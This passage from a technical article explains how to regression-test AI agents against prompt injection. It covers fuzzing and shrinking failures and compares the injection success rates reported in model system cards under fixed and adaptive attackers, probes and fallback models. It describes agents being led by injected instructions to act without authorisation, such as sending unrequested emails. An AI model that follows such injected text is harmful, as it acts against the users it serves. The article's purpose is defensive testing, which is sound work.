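AISLE sells this kind of analysis, and the figures are its own. Fort doesn't give the number of false alarms, the cost or the flaws the system missed. AISLE's share of the advisories also depends on how many other people were looking and what they chose to report.

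Code analysis can't establish how often a live model will follow an injected instruction, so someone has to run the agent to find out. ChainFuzzer uses the code to find a possible route, then runs the agent to confirm it. Microsoft's researchers similarly found the gap in Claude Code's file-reading tool only after giving their model the code.

### From a fuzzing discovery to a small test

Suppose a fuzzer gives the email assistant a long email thread, two attachments and a calendar invitation, and the assistant sends an unrequested message to the team. This case makes a poor regression test because it is slow and the cause of the failure is unclear. Developers can remove one item at a time and rerun the case, leaving the item out if the failure still occurs. Property-based testing libraries automate this process, called shrinking.

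Shrinking is less reliable with a live model. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs, it will be absent from five runs in a row about 33% of the time, so the developers could remove an irrelevant item and wrongly conclude that it was needed to cause the failure. They can do more runs for each removal, or replay the model's saved response when they are testing code that acts on it.

If only the invitation's title remains at the end, and the assembled prompt contains it without a label, the developers can write two small exact tests of the kinds described earlier. One checks the label on a harmless invitation, and the other uses a scripted model to check the limit on sending. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* points out that a scripted model responds immediately and avoids the cost of a live one. Once each test has failed without its fix and passed with it, the developers can save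 the test in a format such as an OWASP scenario.

They should also keep the original case for live tests, since the long thread may have made the model more likely to follow the instruction. They should also use the invitation as a seed for later fuzzing, because the small test covers only the title and invitations have other fields.

### Costs, weak oracles and simulated services

Wu and colleagues needed 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and about 121 million tokens to test 20 agents. That is about 3.4 hours per agent, which is reasonable for an occasional search but slow for every code change. Searches that keep adjusting an attack to the model's responses need more computation. He and colleagues used only 40 of their 420 AgentDojo test cases for two such searches, because running both on all 420 could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence. A project can schedule such searches for major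 releases or new integrations.

An oracle also limits what a search can find. ChainFuzzer looks for five kinds of flaw, involving commands, program code, network requests, database queries and page templates. An unauthorised message sent by the email assistant through its normal mail tool would not fit any of them. The oracle for commands may also be too broad, because it counts a flaw whenever test input influences the text that reaches a command-running function, even if there is no harmful effect. Some of the 121 command flaws may therefore be less serious than they sound.

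Milev and colleagues selected 32 of LangChain's 96 community tools, and none of the 32 needed an API key. This made the experiment easier to repeat, but such a selection can leave out the most sensitive services, because tools that connect to private email or business accounts usually need a key.

Simulated services let a fuzzer try destructive actions safely, but they return only the data their developers included. A simulated calendar that returns only a title and a time can't reveal that the organiser's name is missing a label. Test environments can also hide flaws by blocking network access or leaving out credentials. If a fuzzer reports no leaks from such an environment, the team should first check that an ordinary permitted request can get out.

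## Model system cards: measuring resistance again for every new model

Suppose the developers of the email assistant leave its code unchanged for six months but switch to each new model as it comes out. The caterer's email is still labelled, but the new model may ignore the label, so the developers have to remeasure whatever depended on the old model's behaviour.

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model. Anthropic's cards include how often prompt injection succeeded, which makes them the closest thing to a public regression test for models, but Anthropic changes the tests almost as often as it releases models. New models arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. In November, Mowshowitz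 (2026) reviewed another in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

A fixed test uses the same saved attacks on every model. It is easy to repeat, and it compares models fairly as long as nobody has tuned the attacks or the models to each other. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses a model's responses to improve the attacks, as a determined person would.

The main fixed test in the 2026 cards is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking models. Gray Swan builds the benchmark from competition entries, removing duplicates and keeping the attacks that work on several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface. Its score is the probability that at least one of a given number of attack attempts succeeds.

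For adaptive testing, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attack tool also made by Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic built the third test, which allows ten attempts in each of more than 100 browser environments. For the September card, the testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models.

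Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security" and cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that defences that worked well against fixed attacks did far worse once the attacker could adapt.

### Results from February to September 2026

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the Shade and browser tests. In each cell, the first figure is for the model alone and the second is for the model with safeguards. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic calls this combination of probes and classifier auto mode. All the models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

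| Model and date of results | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 0% / – | 17.8% / – | – |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Mythos 5, July | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.30% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.28% / 0% |
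| Opus 5, September | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.09% / 0% |
| Fable 5, September | 9.70% / 2.42% | 2.50% / 1.93% | 6.04% / 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 9.26% / 2.05% | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2.64% / 0% |

The improvement is clearest in computer use. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt this rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so Anthropic was probably already using 14 scenarios. Without safeguards, Shade attacks succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5.

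OpenAI's and Google's models appear beside Claude only in the fixed IPI benchmark. In July, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. In September, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any non-Anthropic model, at 9.2%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while the rivals' public services may have had some. Anthropic published this comparison, which favors its own models, but the gaps are large.

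The July results also varied widely between models within one version. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%), but the rate was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A project that switched from Sol to Luna would more than double its exposure on this benchmark while keeping the same version number.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures for a newer model. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail, and it means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. It isn't comparable with the IPI scores, because the rate depends on how strong the attacks are.

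### Where a newer model did worse

A difference between two models is good evidence of a regression only if both were tested on the same attacks under the same settings and the difference is too large to be due to chance. A few differences in the cards nearly meet that standard.

Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but resisted browser attacks better. In July, 12 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 48 against Opus 5. At least one attack worked in nine environments for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 5, so Opus 5 mostly failed more often in a similar number of environments. In computer use, Opus 5 was more resistant. Anthropic wouldn't call this a regression because the models belong to different product lines. But a project that switches from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 to get a more capable model could become less resistant to attacks in the browser and more resistant in computer use.

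Mythos 5 also fell slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, where Anthropic placed it between that model and Opus 4.8, though it had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives that model's computer-use rate as 0.43%, compared with 0.82% for Mythos 5 in July. The browser rates were 0.68% for Mythos Preview and 29.7% for Mythos 5. This larger difference is weaker evidence of a regression because Anthropic had replaced a set of 148 environments with one of 129, and nothing shows that the attacks were equally strong.

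The same caution applies to coding, where the rate was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8. An attack tool trained on more recent models could account for the entire increase. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. Turning thinking on made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding, where the attack success rate was 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without, but less resistant in the browser, where it was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without. A project that turns thinking off to save money therefore needs to rerun its tests in the environment where its agent works.

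In July, thinking seemed to make little difference to how well Opus 5 resisted attacks in computer use. Gray Swan then found that its runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic had changed the default and the test code didn't set the option. In Anthropic's corrected results, 5 of 2,800 attacks succeeded with thinking (0.18%) and 100 of 2,800 without it (3.57%). Anyone who had turned thinking off because of the July figures would have been relying on tests run with thinking on.

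### One model, two sets of scores

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July and again in September, and the model's scores changed substantially between the two system cards. The table shows results without prompt injection safeguards.

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | Scenarios increased from 28 to 37, and attacks from 1,130 to 1,804 |
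| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% | Another model answered some requests |
| Computer use, "without thinking" | 0.39% | 3.57% | Thinking was really off |
| Browser, with thinking | 3.70% | 2.09% | Environments fell from 129 to 110 |

The increase from 2.0% in the first card to 4.8% in the second may reflect only a harder test, so it doesn't establish a regression. The September card allows a direct comparison because it also reports Fable 5.1's score on the same attacks, which was 1.0%.

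Older results are even harder to compare with newer ones. In November 2025, Anthropic reported Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored so close to the best possible result that there was little difference between releases. Anthropic based its claim that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark.

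The change in the coding test affected the product as well as the measurement. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When one blocks a request to a newer model, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The September tests included these fallbacks for the first time, to reflect what customers get.

Opus 4.8, which is easier to mislead, answered most of the requests in the coding test. It handled 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. For Opus 5, 57% of requests fell back. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its attack success rate in the coding test with thinking was nearly the same in both cards (0.31% and 0.3%). This supports Anthropic's view that fallbacks explain almost all of the gap between the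 models.

In the browser test, fallbacks to the older model occurred in about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. A safeguard against one danger therefore weakened protection against another, exposing customers who had chosen the new model to the old one's weaknesses. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

This did not show up on the fixed benchmark, where attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in runs that fell back (one of 1,653) and runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (four of 5,471).

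An agent project should therefore record which model answered each request, if the provider discloses it. Otherwise a test labelled "Fable 5.1" may mostly measure Opus 4.8, and a change in a classifier could look like a change in the model.

### What a stronger attacker found

Gray Swan also trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios and published the results together. These are the per-attempt rates with thinking on.

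| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

This is the best recent evidence for the 2025 finding about adaptive attacks. Opus 5 resisted about 97% of attempts with the older attack tool but about 9% with the stronger one, and only the attacker changed. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1 against the older tool but much worse against the stronger one.

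Fallbacks again distort the result for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was among those. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have passed the more dangerous-looking requests to Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

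The probes blocked most attempts against Opus 5, but with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 with probes on, the attacker succeeded in 36 of 40. Anthropic calls this a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well. Repeated attempts also make real attackers easier to detect.

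### Continuous red teaming and rapid updates

The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% strongly supports continuous testing. If Gray Swan had kept the older tool, Anthropic would have continued to publish reassuring numbers about coding. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder. If that is right, one round of testing is not enough, and developers have to keep finding and responding to new attacks. An automated tool can make thousands of attempts on every release, which human testers can't.

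Developers can also improve safeguards without waiting for a new model. When Anthropic released a new version of its Claude for Chrome browser extension, it tested four models without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones, against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Anthropic reported significant progress since the extension's first release. Testing each layer separately is also good practice in regression testing, because a better filter can otherwise hide a model that has become less resistant.

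But each rapid update could undo an old fix. The fallbacks to Opus 4.8 came from safeguards that worked as intended against other risks. Training on newly discovered attacks can also backfire when most of them repeat one technique, as He and colleagues found.

### Why a score can't certify a particular agent

The average attack success rate across scenarios can differ greatly from the rate in any one of them. In July, Shade's published average against Opus 5 in computer use was 0.54%, but all of its successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. That makes about 15 successes in 200 attempts in that scenario, or 7.5%. An agent whose work resembled that scenario would be much less safe than a reader would expect from the average.

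Resistance depends just as much on the setting. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in coding but a 17.8% failure rate in computer use. Within one setting, each project also has its own system prompt, tools and trust labels, and any of them can change how the model responds. Opus 5 might resist nearly every attack in Anthropic's browser test and still follow an instruction in one of OpenClaw's mislabelled "System:" events, because the software had presented that text as trusted.

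Safeguards also depend on the product. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its products, and they are always on in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The 0% results in the browser test apply to Cowork with auto mode enabled. A developer who connects the same model to an independent agent can't assume that the probes or auto mode will be present, so the results for the model alone may be closer to what that agent's users would experience.

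The published rates can also overstate the risk. An attacker has little to gain from an email assistant that can only read one message and write a summary, whatever the model's score. A low rate for a single attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. For Opus 5 on the September IPI benchmark, an attacker's chance of success rose from 0.4% with one attempt to 4.8% with 15.

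The cards still help teams decide what to test. They give a team about to move a browser agent from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 a specific reason to test injected text on web pages, and a team that plans to turn thinking off a reason to test computer use. Each team should run its saved cases on both models in the same week, with the same prompts, tools and safeguards, set the thinking option explicitly, and compare the results case by case. It should do this while the provider still offers the old model, because afterwards it can't check whether a failure is new.
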